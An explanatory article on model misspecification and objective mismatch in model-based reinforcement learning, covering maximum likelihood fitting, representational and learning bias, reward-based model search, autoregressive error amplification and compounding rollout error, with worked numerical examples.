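# Model misspecification and objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning

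## Planning with a learned model, and what it means for the model class to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to choose actions that earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses its experience to build a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of the environment, or a distribution over next states, from the current state and an action. The agent then plans by using the model to compare the predicted consequences of different actions before acting.

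The learner picks its model from a fixed set of candidates, such as all settings of a simulator's physical constants or of a neural network's weights. Model misspecification means that no candidate matches the environment, so the agent has to act on a model that is wrong somewhere. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, calls misspecification inevitable "in problems of genuine interest". Most learners also choose the model that predicts most accurately, although the agent needs one that helps it earn reward. Researchers call this gap objective mismatch.

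### The decision problem

The standard description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay.

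Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells end the episode. From the three cells between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can move up or down, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell. The best policy is always to move down. With γ = 0.9, this policy's value function, its expected return from each state, is 1 at cell 3, 0.9 at cell 2 and 0.81 at cell 1.

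The Bellman operator computes such values by looking one step ahead. Given a guess V at the value function of a policy π, it produces a new guess:

(BV)(s) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], where a = π(s) and s′ follows p(· | s, a)

If the initial guess is zero everywhere, the first application gives cell 3 its correct value of 1, the second gives cell 2 its value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81. A fourth changes nothing. In general, each application multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so repeated applications converge on the true values. If the operator uses the best action in each state instead of the policy's action, the same procedure (value iteration) converges on the values of the optimal policy. But every application requires p, which the agent usually does not know.

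### Learning a model and using it

Model-free methods do not need p. Q-learning, for instance, stores an estimated return for each state-action pair. After every real transition, it moves the estimate toward the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This does not require predicting the next state, so there is no dynamics model to get wrong. However, Murphy notes that such methods may need a great many interactions with the environment, which is a serious drawback on a physical robot.

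A model-based agent works in a loop. It acts for a while and records the transitions, fits a dynamics model to them, plans with the model, and acts on the plan, which yields new transitions for the next fit. The reward function may be known, or the agent may learn it in the same way. The agent's current policy determines which states it visits, and therefore what data the next model is fitted to.

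Agents use the model in two main ways. The first is decision-time planning, in which the agent simulates many candidate action sequences from its current state, feeding each prediction back into the model to get the next. Each simulated trajectory is called a rollout. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. The simplest version draws the sequences at random. The cross-entropy method draws a batch, keeps the best few, and centres the next batch on them.

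In background planning, the agent trains a policy on experience simulated by the model, so it doesn't need to search when it acts. The 1990 design Dyna trains on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, while the more recent Dreamer agents train on trajectories simulated in a compact learned state. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that background planning does better than decision-time planning when both take their classical forms, but that modern decision-time planners match or beat it. In both kinds of planning, the agent's behaviour depends on predictions about actions it may never have tried.

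### What maximum likelihood selects

The learner usually fits the model by maximum likelihood, picking the available model m that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability. This probability is a product over transitions, so it is convenient to take logarithms and maximise the average of log m(s′ | s, a) over the data.

As the data grow without limit, this average approaches an expectation. Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. With (s, a) drawn from μ and s′ from the true distribution p,

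E[log m(s′ | s, a)] = E[log p(s′ | s, a)] − E[KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ m(· | s, a))]

The last term contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ m), the average under p of log(p/m). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Since the first term on the right does not involve m, the model that maximises the left side is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the training distribution μ.

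Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this for independent draws from a single distribution and describe the limit as a projection of the true distribution onto the model class. Halbert White gave rigorous conditions for the result in Econometrica (1982), and Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extended the theory to conditional models, which include dynamics models. Successive transitions are not independent, but White's later monograph also covers dependent data, according to Cosma Shalizi's review.

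A slippery version of the column shows what the projection does. Suppose that moves always succeed in cells 1 and 2, that half of them fail in cell 3 and leave the agent where it was, and that every model in the class has a single success probability for all cells. If 80% of the recorded moves come from cells 1 and 2 and 20% from cell 3, maximum likelihood, which does not use reward, converges on 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is wrong for every cell. If half the data came from cell 3, the estimate would be 0.75.

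### Realizability and misspecification

Talvitie defines the dynamics model class as the set of models that the learning algorithm could produce. The class is misspecified if it contains no model that matches p in every state the agent can reach. If it does contain one, the problem is realizable. The single-probability class above is misspecified for the slippery column, and a class with a separate probability for each cell would make the problem realizable. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes a class that captures the truth at least approximately. The 2023 paper *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* observes that this work has largely left open how complex such a class would have to be, and studies that question.

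A class can also be wrong because of what its models take as input. In Talvitie's example, a simplified video game called Shooter, the model predicts each pixel of the next screen from the 7 × 5 patch of pixels around it. When a bullet is about to hit a target, some of the target's pixels are too far from the bullet for their patches to include it. The model then can't predict the explosion correctly with any choice of parameters, although the game follows simple rules.

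Hidden state has the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* describes a robot that can only see forward and has to decide whether to back up, which is worthwhile only if a battery charger is behind it. A model that maps the current camera image to the next outcome must make the same prediction whether or not the charger is there. If the charger was present half the time in the training data, the model will predict a successful recharge with probability one half. That frequency depends on where the robot drove while gathering data, so a new policy may change it.

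The obvious remedy is to add memory. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* recommends enlarging the agent's internal state until it distinguishes the ambiguous situations, which restores the Markov property. A fixed window of recent observations may still not be enough. Gallant and White (1997), in *Finite Lag Estimation of Non-Markovian Processes*, analyse this approximation, in which the fitted model uses a fixed number of past steps but the true process has no such limit. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011), in *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, surveyed real applications of sequential decision making and found that several suffered from states that looked alike to the agent.

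### What misspecification is not

Misspecification causes errors that no amount of data can remove, unlike the errors caused by having too little data. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, show the difference on a simulated cart-pole, where a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. They added a downward wind that their model class, the standard cart-pole equations with three adjustable constants, could not express. With the maximum likelihood model, the planner earned an average total reward of 171 after both 50 and 20,000 episodes of training data. A planner given the true dynamics earned about 447. A much larger model, a table of transition probabilities over a fine grid of states, began at 52 because it had too little data, but rose to 248 by 20,000 episodes and caught up with the true model after roughly 50,000.

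Imperfect optimisation is a separate problem. Training may stop at a poor model when the class contains a better one, and a planner may choose badly even with a perfect model. Murphy gives a two-step problem in which a planner that commits to both actions in advance has an expected return of at most 20, while one that chooses the second action after observing the result of the first always gets 30. Both planners use the true dynamics, so a better model would not help.

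Randomness in the environment does not make a model class wrong either. A coin toss is unpredictable, but a model that gives each side probability one half is exactly right. An agent can easily mistake a wrong class for a random environment because, as Talvitie points out, complexity that the model fails to capture looks like randomness. Atari 2600 games are fully deterministic, yet human players often perceive them as random.

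### Large neural networks

A large network can represent a vast range of functions, and scale reduces the problem. Murphy describes DreamerV4, whose video model, trained on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, is accurate enough to train policies entirely in simulation. But even a very flexible model class need not contain the true environment in practice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a model of the physical world as a compression made with finite computing resources. It adds that an agent perceives only a local region, which the rest of the world keeps affecting from outside. The shortage of capacity is even more severe for an embedded agent, which is part of the environment it models.

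The form of a network's output can also prevent it from representing the true distribution of outcomes, however many layers it has. Suppose that backing up leaves the robot's battery at either 20% or 100%, with equal probability. A network that outputs a normal distribution will, at its maximum likelihood fit, predict a mean of 60% with a standard deviation of 40 points. A network that outputs a single number and trains on squared error will also predict 60%, although the battery is never at 60% after this action. Outputs that assign probabilities to discrete outcomes avoid this error, but they don't help when the camera cannot see the charger.

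### Representational bias and learning bias

A wrong model does not always reduce the return. In the slippery column, the fitted success probability of 0.9 still leads the planner to move down everywhere, which is optimal. The relevant measure is the return that the agent's policy earns in the real environment. Joseph and colleagues, building on Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, split the loss in this return into two parts. For a given planner, every model in the class yields a policy, and one of those policies earns the highest return in the real environment.

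- Representational bias is the return of the truly optimal policy minus the return of the best policy that any model in the class yields.
- Learning bias is the return of that best available policy minus the return of the policy from the model that the learner actually selects.

Neither can be negative, and together they make up the whole shortfall.

Both can arise in the slippery column. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3, which now has an exit that ends the episode with a reward of 0.95. Moving down is worth about 0.91, because half the attempts fail, so the agent should take the exit. Under the fitted success probability of 0.9, moving down appears to be worth 0.99, so the planner ignores the exit. The same model class includes a model with success probability 0.5, which predicts the column as a whole much worse but leads the planner to the optimal policy. Representational bias is therefore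 zero, and the entire loss of 0.04 is learning bias.

If we add a second exit in cell 1, worth 0.72, and start the agent in that cell, the optimal plan is to walk to cell 3 and leave there, for a discounted return of 0.77. The planner will use the exit in cell 3 only if the model's success probability is below about 0.66, but any model with a probability that low makes the walk look so slow that the planner leaves from cell 1 at once. The best policy that any model in the class yields is to walk down to cell 3 and keep moving down there, for a return of 0.74. The maximum likelihood model yields this policy, so the learning bias is now zero and the loss of 0.03 is all representational.

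Learning bias can be reduced by changing how a model is chosen from the class, but representational bias requires a different class. The cart-pole results show roughly how much reward was lost to each. Joseph and colleagues also searched the three-constant class for the model whose policy had the highest estimated return, and after 20,000 episodes the resulting policy earned 387. If we treat the planner with the true dynamics as optimal, the maximum likelihood model lost about 276 points of reward. At least 216 of those were due to learning bias, since the same class contained a better model, and at most 60 were due to representational bias.

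## How the best-fitting model can produce a bad policy

On the cart-pole, a planner with a poorly chosen model acts hundreds of times per episode, so it is hard to see where the planner loses reward. The same kind of loss is easier to see in a problem with a single decision.

### Two machines and one probability

Suppose an agent has records of plays on two slot machines. Each play either succeeds or fails. Machine A succeeds with probability 0.9 and accounts for 90% of the records. Machine B succeeds with probability 0.1 and accounts for the other 10%. Every model in the class assigns both machines the same success probability, q, so no model is right about both. The agent must decide whether to play B once. A success on B pays 1, a failure costs 4, and not playing pays 0. Machine A pays nothing either way.

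Maximum likelihood sets q to the overall success rate in the records, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Under this model, playing B is worth 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 4 = 0.10, so the planner plays it. The true value of playing B is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5.

The planner values a play of B at 5q − 4, which is negative when q is below 0.8. Many models in the class therefore lead to the right decision, including q = 0.1, which is exactly right about B. However, q = 0.1 predicts the records as a whole badly. Its average log loss, −(0.82 ln q + 0.18 ln(1 − q)), is 1.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against 0.47 for q = 0.82. Maximum likelihood selects q = 0.82 even over q = 0.79, which would lead to the right decision and has a log loss only 0.003 nats above the minimum.

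More data makes the agent more likely to play when it should decline. With 100 recorded plays, chance variation puts the estimate below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, and the agent correctly declines. With 10,000 plays, the estimate falls below 0.8 less than one time in a million.

How well the model fits does not limit how much the resulting policy can lose. If we multiply all payoffs by 1,000, the records, the likelihoods and the selected q stay the same, but the planner now predicts a gain of 100 and its policy loses 3,500 on average.

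Joseph and colleagues would call the whole loss of 3.5 learning bias, because the model class contains models that yield the optimal policy. Fitting q only to the plays of B would remove the loss. So would using data in which A makes up less than 87.5% of the records, because the estimate would then drop below 0.8. The agent had data on B, so its failure differs from that of a planner that heads for states absent from its training data.

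### Which errors change the decision

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, proved that the model that best fits the data is not necessarily the one that gives the best decisions. They also worked out what a model has to get right. Let V* be the value function of the optimal policy in the real environment. A model m yields the optimal policy if

E[V*(s′)] under p − E[V*(s′)] under m = Δ

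with the same constant Δ for every state and action. Such a model can be wrong about every outcome, as long as its errors shift the value of all actions equally.

With q = 0.82, the model overstates the value of playing B by 3.6 and is right about the value of not playing, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. With q = 0.7, it still overstates the value of playing by 3 but ranks them correctly. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The planner only needs the best action in each state to be the same under the model as in reality. Neither requirement resembles the usual training objectives of maximising likelihood or minimising squared error.

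Even a model with no average error can produce a bad policy. In one example, an agent buys and sells energy stored in a battery, and the buying price is twice the selling price. Local production and consumption randomly change the battery's charge by up to 5% of capacity per step. The fitted model predicts the mean next charge exactly but leaves out this noise. Under the model, the agent can safely sell until the battery is empty. In reality, the noise would then push the charge below the permitted range about half the time, incurring a high penalty. Anand and colleagues found that the resulting policy differed markedly from the optimal one.

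Adding noise to the model is one remedy, but provably not the only one. Under a condition that keeps values finite, some model that predicts a single next state for each action also yields the optimal policy. That model's predictions generally differ from the mean next state, so a learner that minimises squared error will not find it.

### Reward-based model search

If the learner's selection rule causes the loss, the obvious fix is to select models by the reward they lead to. Joseph and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in 2013 with an algorithm called reward-based model search. It treats the model's parameters as an indirect way of specifying a policy:

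1. Start from a candidate model and compute the policy that is optimal under it.
2. Estimate that policy's return in the real environment from recorded data.
3. Move one parameter up and down by a fixed step, and repeat the planning and the estimation for both new models.
4. Keep the change if it raises the estimated return. When no change to any parameter helps, halve the step.

The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so the algorithm repeats it from many random starting points and from the maximum likelihood model.

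The second step is the difficult one, because the data come from other policies. The algorithm uses model-free Monte Carlo (Fonteneau et al., 2010), which joins recorded transitions into artificial episodes. From the start state, it takes the action the candidate policy would choose, finds the recorded transition with the closest state and action, and moves to the state that followed in the recording. It repeats this until the episode is complete, using each transition only once. The average return of several such episodes is the estimate. For the two machines, this means averaging the payoffs of the recorded plays of B, which gives about −3.5 and leads the search to some q below 0.8.

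Joseph and colleagues compared the algorithm with maximum likelihood on two simulated tasks and one physical machine. In mountain car, an underpowered car in a valley has to drive back and forth to reach the top of the right-hand hill. It loses a point per time step, and an episode ends after 500 steps, so a score of −500 means the car never reached the top. They added a rock that slows the car and a second valley on the left, which has different dynamics and which a good policy never visits. The model class left out the rock and used the same two parameters for both valleys. On the cart-pole, they varied the strength of the unmodelled wind.

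| Task | Maximum likelihood | Reward-based search | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, second valley, no rock | −500 | −100 | −98 |
| Mountain car, second valley, rock of strength 0.01 | −500 | −116 | −107 |
| Mountain car, second valley, rock of strength 0.04 | −500 | −481 | −156 |
| Cart-pole, wind 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
| Cart-pole, wind 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| Cart-pole, wind 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

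Like machine A, the second valley supplies data that pull the shared parameters away from the values that suit the valley where the car has to drive. With these data removed by hand and no rock, maximum likelihood scored −98, as good as the true model. But removing the data was not enough when there was a rock of strength 0.01, and the score fell back to −500.

Maximum likelihood can fail abruptly in cart-pole as the wind increases. At a wind of 0.1, it did slightly better than reward-based search. At 0.3, it scored 370 points lower than the true model, and learning bias accounted for at least 342 of them. In mountain car with the strongest rocks, the model class probably contained no good model. At strength 0.04, reward-based search did little better than maximum likelihood, although a planner with the true model still reached the goal.

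The physical test used a cart-pole in a channel of flowing water. The pole was a flat plate hinged to a motorised cart, and the controller had to keep it pointing upstream while the current pushed it round. Nobody could write down the true dynamics of the water. The researchers used the same three-constant equations as in the simulation and fitted them to about 45 minutes of data from poor hand-designed controllers, none of which had kept the plate in position for more than a few seconds. The maximum likelihood model's controller lasted 0.8 seconds on average, and one based on a large table of transition probabilities lasted 1.1. Reward-based search produced a controller that lasted the full 10 seconds in all ten trials. The three-constant model left out the fluid, but it was good enough to control the plate when its constants were chosen to maximise reward.

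The method depends on accurate return estimates. Joseph and colleagues cite a bound on the average error of these estimates. The bound is proportional to the largest gap in the data, which is the greatest distance from any state-action pair to its kth nearest recorded neighbour, where k is the total number of transitions in the artificial episodes. The bound goes to zero as the data become dense everywhere. If computation is also unlimited, the search then finds the best model in the class, and learning bias disappears.

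In practice the data are never that dense. Halving the gaps in a space with d dimensions takes roughly 2^d times as many transitions, which is feasible for a cart-pole but not for camera images. The bound also requires the policy's action to change smoothly with the state, but the simulated cart-pole's policies switch between two fixed forces. With limited data, a step that raises the estimated return can lower the real one. Requiring the estimated gain to exceed twice the error bound would guard against this, but only on average over possible data sets. The search also has to solve a new planning problem for every candidate model, which is manageable with two or three parameters but would take a great deal of computation for a large neural network.

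### Rare contexts in sequence models

In the two-machine example, the common data outweighed the rare data that mattered. Conversely, a rare situation can spoil the fit everywhere else. Recent theoretical work studies this in autoregressive models, which generate a sequence one element at a time, with each element depending on the ones before it. Language models are autoregressive, and so is a dynamics model that simulates a trajectory state by state.

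The theory needs a measure of how far apart two distributions over whole sequences are. The squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is

h²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum runs over all possible sequences x. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no sequences in common. If every sequence earns a total reward between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under P and Q differ by at most h. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises, has no upper limit. It can become very large because of one rare sequence to which the model gives almost no probability.

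When the model class contains the true model, the squared Hellinger error of maximum likelihood shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate that need not depend on the sequence length H. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the class does not contain the true model, this error can exceed that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to H, even with unlimited data. If models in the class may assign zero probability to events that happen, the factor has no limit, because maximum likelihood rejects an otherwise excellent model after one such event.

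*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a simple example. Each sequence consists of a context, either rare or common, followed by H bits. The rare context occurs with probability 1/H, and every bit after it is 1. After the common context, the bits are fair coin tosses. Each model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Under the model, each bit is 1 with probability σ(θ) in the rare context and σ(θ/√H) in the common one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

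At θ = 0 the model treats every bit as a fair coin toss. This is exactly right in the common context, so the squared Hellinger error is at most 2/H. Maximum likelihood nevertheless selects θ = 1. To see why, take H = 10,000 and compare the two settings:

- In the rare context, θ = 1 raises the probability of each observed bit from 0.5 to 0.73, which saves 0.38 nats per bit. The context occurs once in 10,000 sequences but contains 10,000 bits, so the average saving is 0.38 nats per sequence.
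- In the common context, θ = 1 raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to about 0.5025, which costs only 0.125 nats per sequence.

The log loss therefore falls, but sequences in the common context now contain 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000, an excess of half a standard deviation. The squared Hellinger error rises from 0.0002, the best achievable, to about 0.06. For a reward that depends on the number of ones, the model can be wrong about the expected reward by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With θ = 0, the error would be at most 0.0001 for any reward function on that scale.

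The selection rule alone causes this. The bits are independent once the context is fixed, so early mistakes do not feed into later predictions.

A different rule, Baraud and Birgé's ρ-estimator, can avoid the problem in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that it keeps the factor constant regardless of H. It compares each model with its rivals using a bounded function of their likelihood ratio, so no single sequence can dominate. But finding the model that does best against its strongest rival is impractical for large classes. Methods that add up a separate loss for each step are much easier to run, but the researchers proved that all such methods have a factor of order H in the worst case when the class allows a separate choice of model at each step. The proof's construction is rather extreme, since the best model's error in it is only 2^(−H). The researchers left open whether another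 efficient algorithm could achieve a factor of H^c with c below 1.

Jiang and colleagues answered yes, with c = 1/2. Their result covers binary sequences and models in which the log-odds of the next bit are linear in d features, with both features and parameters bounded. The algorithm gives less weight to sequences that would pull the parameters unusually hard in one direction, but keeps a small contribution from the ordinary likelihood. It runs in polynomial time and achieves a factor of order √H, or of order d if that is smaller. In the rare-context instance, d is 1, so the factor no longer grows with H.

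They also proved that efficient learners that must output a model from the class cannot do better than √H if the guarantee has to hold for any number of features. The proof assumes, as is standard, that some problems in NP have no efficient randomised algorithm. It is still unknown whether an efficient learner could do better by returning a model from outside the class.

### When a good fit is enough

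These are worst-case results, and they depend on the error measure. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measured the error of both the learned model and the best model in the class by Kullback-Leibler divergence. By this measure, for models with bounded log-probability ratios, maximum likelihood comes within a constant factor of the best model's error, whatever the sequence length. Longer sequences increase only the part of the error that more data can remove. They call the growth with H an artefact of the Hellinger measure.

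That claim is too strong for an agent whose goal is reward. Pinsker's inequality does guarantee a small loss when the divergence is small. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under the model and the truth differ by at most the square root of half the divergence. But in the rare-context instance, no model in the class has a small divergence. The selected model, θ = 1, has a divergence of 0.44, which guarantees only that the reward error is below 0.47. The guarantee is even weaker for θ = 0, which has a divergence of 0.69, although its actual error is about 2,000 times smaller than that of θ = 1. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues is useful when the class contains a model with low divergence, but it gives only a loose bound on the error of a good model whose divergence is high.

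B makes up 10% of the data, so the divergence on B is at most ten times the average. By the same inequality, any model of the two machines with an average divergence below 0.098 nats would therefore lead to the right decision, even one with a separate probability for each machine. The best model with a single q has an average divergence of 0.146 nats, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The threshold would be lower if B were rarer in the data, and if B were missing, no fit could guarantee the right decision.

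Maximum likelihood can work very well in realizable problems. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines it with optimistic planning, which assumes the most favourable model consistent with the data, and with pessimistic planning, which assumes the least favourable. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the dynamics are the same at every step, the paper's bounds on lost reward barely depend on task length.

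Some tasks also tolerate a wrong model. If the dynamics are linear with added Gaussian noise and the cost is quadratic, a model that predicts only the mean next state yields the optimal policy, even though it leaves out the noise. Anand and colleagues argue that this is nearly true for smooth systems that settle into a narrow region around a steady state, as in many robotics and process control tasks where the aim is to hold a set point. The battery is different because its best policy moves across much of the charge range and reaches the empty limit.

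## How prediction errors grow along a simulated trajectory

Choosing between the two slot machines required only one prediction. Most planners require many in a row, and in a rollout each prediction becomes the input to the next. An error at the first step therefore shifts the state from which the model predicts the second step. Researchers call the resulting growth in error "compounding error".

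### The rollout bound

Suppose that the environment and the model are both deterministic. From state s and action a, the environment moves to f(s, a) and the model predicts m(s, a). Both start in the same state and receive the same actions. After k steps the real state is s_k, the simulated state is z_k, and d_k is the distance between them. Two assumptions are enough to bound it:

- The model's one-step error is at most e.
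- The dynamics stretch differences by at most a factor L, so two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart after one step with the same action.

The trick is to compare both trajectories with a third point, f(z_k, a_k), which is where the environment would go from the simulated state. The model's next prediction is within e of this point, and the real next state is within L·d_k of it. Hence

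d_(k+1) ≤ e + L·d_k

Since d_0 is zero, d_1 is at most e, d_2 is at most e + Le, and in general

d_k ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

For a one-step error of e = 0.01 and a rollout of k = 20 steps, the bound is about 0.05 if L = 0.8, 0.2 if L = 1, and 1.9 if L = 1.2. With L = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05, however long the rollout. With L = 1.2, it reaches 73 after 40 steps, and halving the one-step error allows fewer than four extra steps before the bound reaches the same value. A hanging pendulum slowed by friction behaves like the L = 0.8 case, and a pole balanced upright behaves like the L = 1.2 case. Keeping rollouts short, as the algorithm MBPO does, limits the growth for any L. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of analysis to Kavosh Asadi and colleagues (2018).

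The derivation requires the model to be accurate at z_k, a simulated state that may resemble nothing in the training data. If we use m(s_k, a_k) as the third point instead, the model only has to be accurate at real states, but L is then the model's stretching factor. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives the bound in this form. A flexible network can have a much larger L than the environment, so prediction errors can still grow rapidly when the model's error on real states is small.

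The bound describes the worst case and can predict the actual error poorly. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) simulated networks of 50 nodes in which each node's state depends on its neighbours. They estimated L from the network's connections and the model's weights. When every node was linked to every other, the estimate was 225, but the measured error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the estimate was 24, yet rollouts diverged in all three runs.

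### The simulation lemma

A planner compares returns, so the error that matters is the one in a policy's predicted return. The simulation lemma bounds it without any stretching factor. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, for the largest error in any state. Nan Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version with an average:

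|predicted return of π − real return of π| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · E[‖m(· | s, a) − p(· | s, a)‖₁]

V_max is the largest possible return. The expectation is over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment, with later visits discounted. The norm ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences in probability over all next states, so it lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 2 (no overlap).

To see why the lemma holds, we follow the policy through the real environment. At each step, we draw one next state from the model and one from the environment, and score both with V_m, the policy's value function in the model. The discounted sum of the average differences in score equals the difference between the predicted and the real return. Each average difference is at most V_max times the error in probabilities, and the discount weights add up to less than 1/(1 − γ).

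Every prediction in this sum starts from a real state. V_m is still computed recursively, by simulating the policy from there on, but it can never exceed V_max.

The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 gives a bound of 100 × 0.01 × V_max = V_max. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so a prediction could be off by the full 100 and still satisfy the bound. To guarantee that the prediction is off by at most 10% of V_max, the average error would have to be at most 0.001.

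The standard simulation lemma gives a looser bound than necessary. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel (2024) proved a version that is tight, including its constants, and grows less than proportionally with the transition error. Pairing simulated trajectories with real ones shows why the standard bound is loose. If the transition error is at most 0.01 in every state, the trajectories can be paired so that they separate with a probability of at most 0.5% per step, and only rewards after the separation can differ. With γ = 0.99, this limits the error in the return to about a third of V_max, which is still large.

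When the model class is misspecified, more data cannot reduce the average error below a level set by that class. Pinsker's inequality guarantees an average error of 0.001 only if the average divergence is below 0.0000005 nats, but the best single-probability model of the two slot machines had a divergence of 0.146 nats.

### Recursion or the wrong loss

Practitioners often report that compounding prediction errors are particularly bad for model-based methods. In *SkyJEPA*, a study of quadrotor control, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this compounding intrinsic to models that feed predicted states back as inputs, and argue that better loss functions alone do not remove it.

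Jiang finds this hard to reconcile with the simulation lemma, in which error grows only linearly with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). (The survey calls the same dependence quadratic because V_max also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ).) Almost all methods that learn from single transitions, including many model-free ones, accumulate error at least this fast. In planning, the error of popular model-free methods often grows quadratically with the horizon, while that of model-based methods grows linearly.

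Jiang's explanation is that most deep learning systems do not control the error in the lemma. They typically use a deterministic model and train it on squared error. Suppose a robot's next position is 0.500 and the model predicts 0.501. The squared error is one millionth, but the two distributions put all their probability on different points, so the error in the lemma is 2, its maximum. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then 200 times the largest possible return.

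Squared error is still a reasonable loss if nearby states have similar values in the model. The condition is that, for some constant K and all states s and s′,

|V_m(s) − V_m(s′)| ≤ K·‖s − s′‖

The error in the predicted return is then at most γ/(1 − γ) times K times the average distance between the predicted and the real next state. Linear control problems with quadratic costs satisfy the condition over any bounded range of states. For these problems, squared error is also the maximum likelihood loss if the noise is Gaussian. Since V_m belongs to the model, the learner can in principle measure its smoothness or penalise a lack of smoothness.

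But exponential growth is still possible under the smoothness condition. Suppose that the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and that the model, under the policy, multiplies the distance between two states by L at each step. Then K is at most 1 + γL + (γL)² + …. For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 4.8 if L = 0.8 and 100 if L = 1, but the sum diverges if L = 1.2. Jiang's linear rate is correct for a given K, but K can itself grow exponentially with the length of the rollout. A policy that reacts to the state can prevent this. For example, a good controller pushes the falling pole back, so differences shrink even though they would grow under a fixed sequence of forces.

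### States that cannot occur

A model that is wrong about real states can also produce states that the environment never would. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates the consequences with a version of the Shooter game in which the bullseyes move from side to side across the targets. When a bullseye is in the centre, its next position depends on its previous one. The model sees only the current screen, so it gets the bullseyes wrong, but it can predict every other pixel perfectly.

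This flaw makes the model with the lowest one-step error almost useless for planning, even though the agent can score by hitting a target anywhere. The model's first mistake produces a screen unlike any in the training data, which leads to further mistakes, and within a few steps the targets usually dissolve. Another model in the same class makes reasonable predictions on impossible screens, so its rollouts remain usable, but one-step error on real screens cannot distinguish the two models because they make the same errors there.

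Talvitie's remedy, first proposed in 2014 under the name Hallucinated Replay, is to train the model on its own outputs. The 2016 algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the real environment into a state that the current policy, or a separate exploration policy, would visit.
2. Run the environment and the model side by side from that state, with the same randomly chosen actions.
3. At each step, record the simulated state and the action as the input, and the real next state as the target.
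4. Refit the model, make a new plan and repeat.

The model thus learns to return to the real trajectory after an error. Talvitie proved that the resulting "hallucinated" error bounds the planner's value error more tightly than the usual one-step error does. Let M be the largest reward, T the length of the rollout, and s_t and z_t the real and simulated states after the same actions. Then the error in the predicted value is at most

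2M · Σ γ^t · E[1 − m(s_(t+1) | z_t, a_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The ordinary bound uses s_t instead of z_t and weights errors by (γ^t − γ^T)/(1 − γ) instead of γ^t. For γ = 0.9 and T = 15, an error at the first step then has weight 6.9 rather than 0.9. The ordinary bound has to assume that every prediction after a wrong state is also wrong, whereas the hallucinated error is low for a model that recovers from wrong states.

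The proof requires a deterministic environment and rollout actions that do not depend on the state. If the environment is stochastic, the method can penalise a perfect model. Suppose a coin is tossed once and then stays as it fell. If the real coin lands heads and the simulated one lands tails, the model correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the training target is heads.

In Talvitie's experiments with moving bullseyes, standard training failed completely, while training on the model's outputs led to a good policy. With fixed bullseyes, where the model class contained a perfect model, standard training did better because the simulated inputs were noisier. Training on the model's outputs thus helps only when the model class is misspecified. It reduces learning bias by leading the learner to pick a more useful model from the same class.

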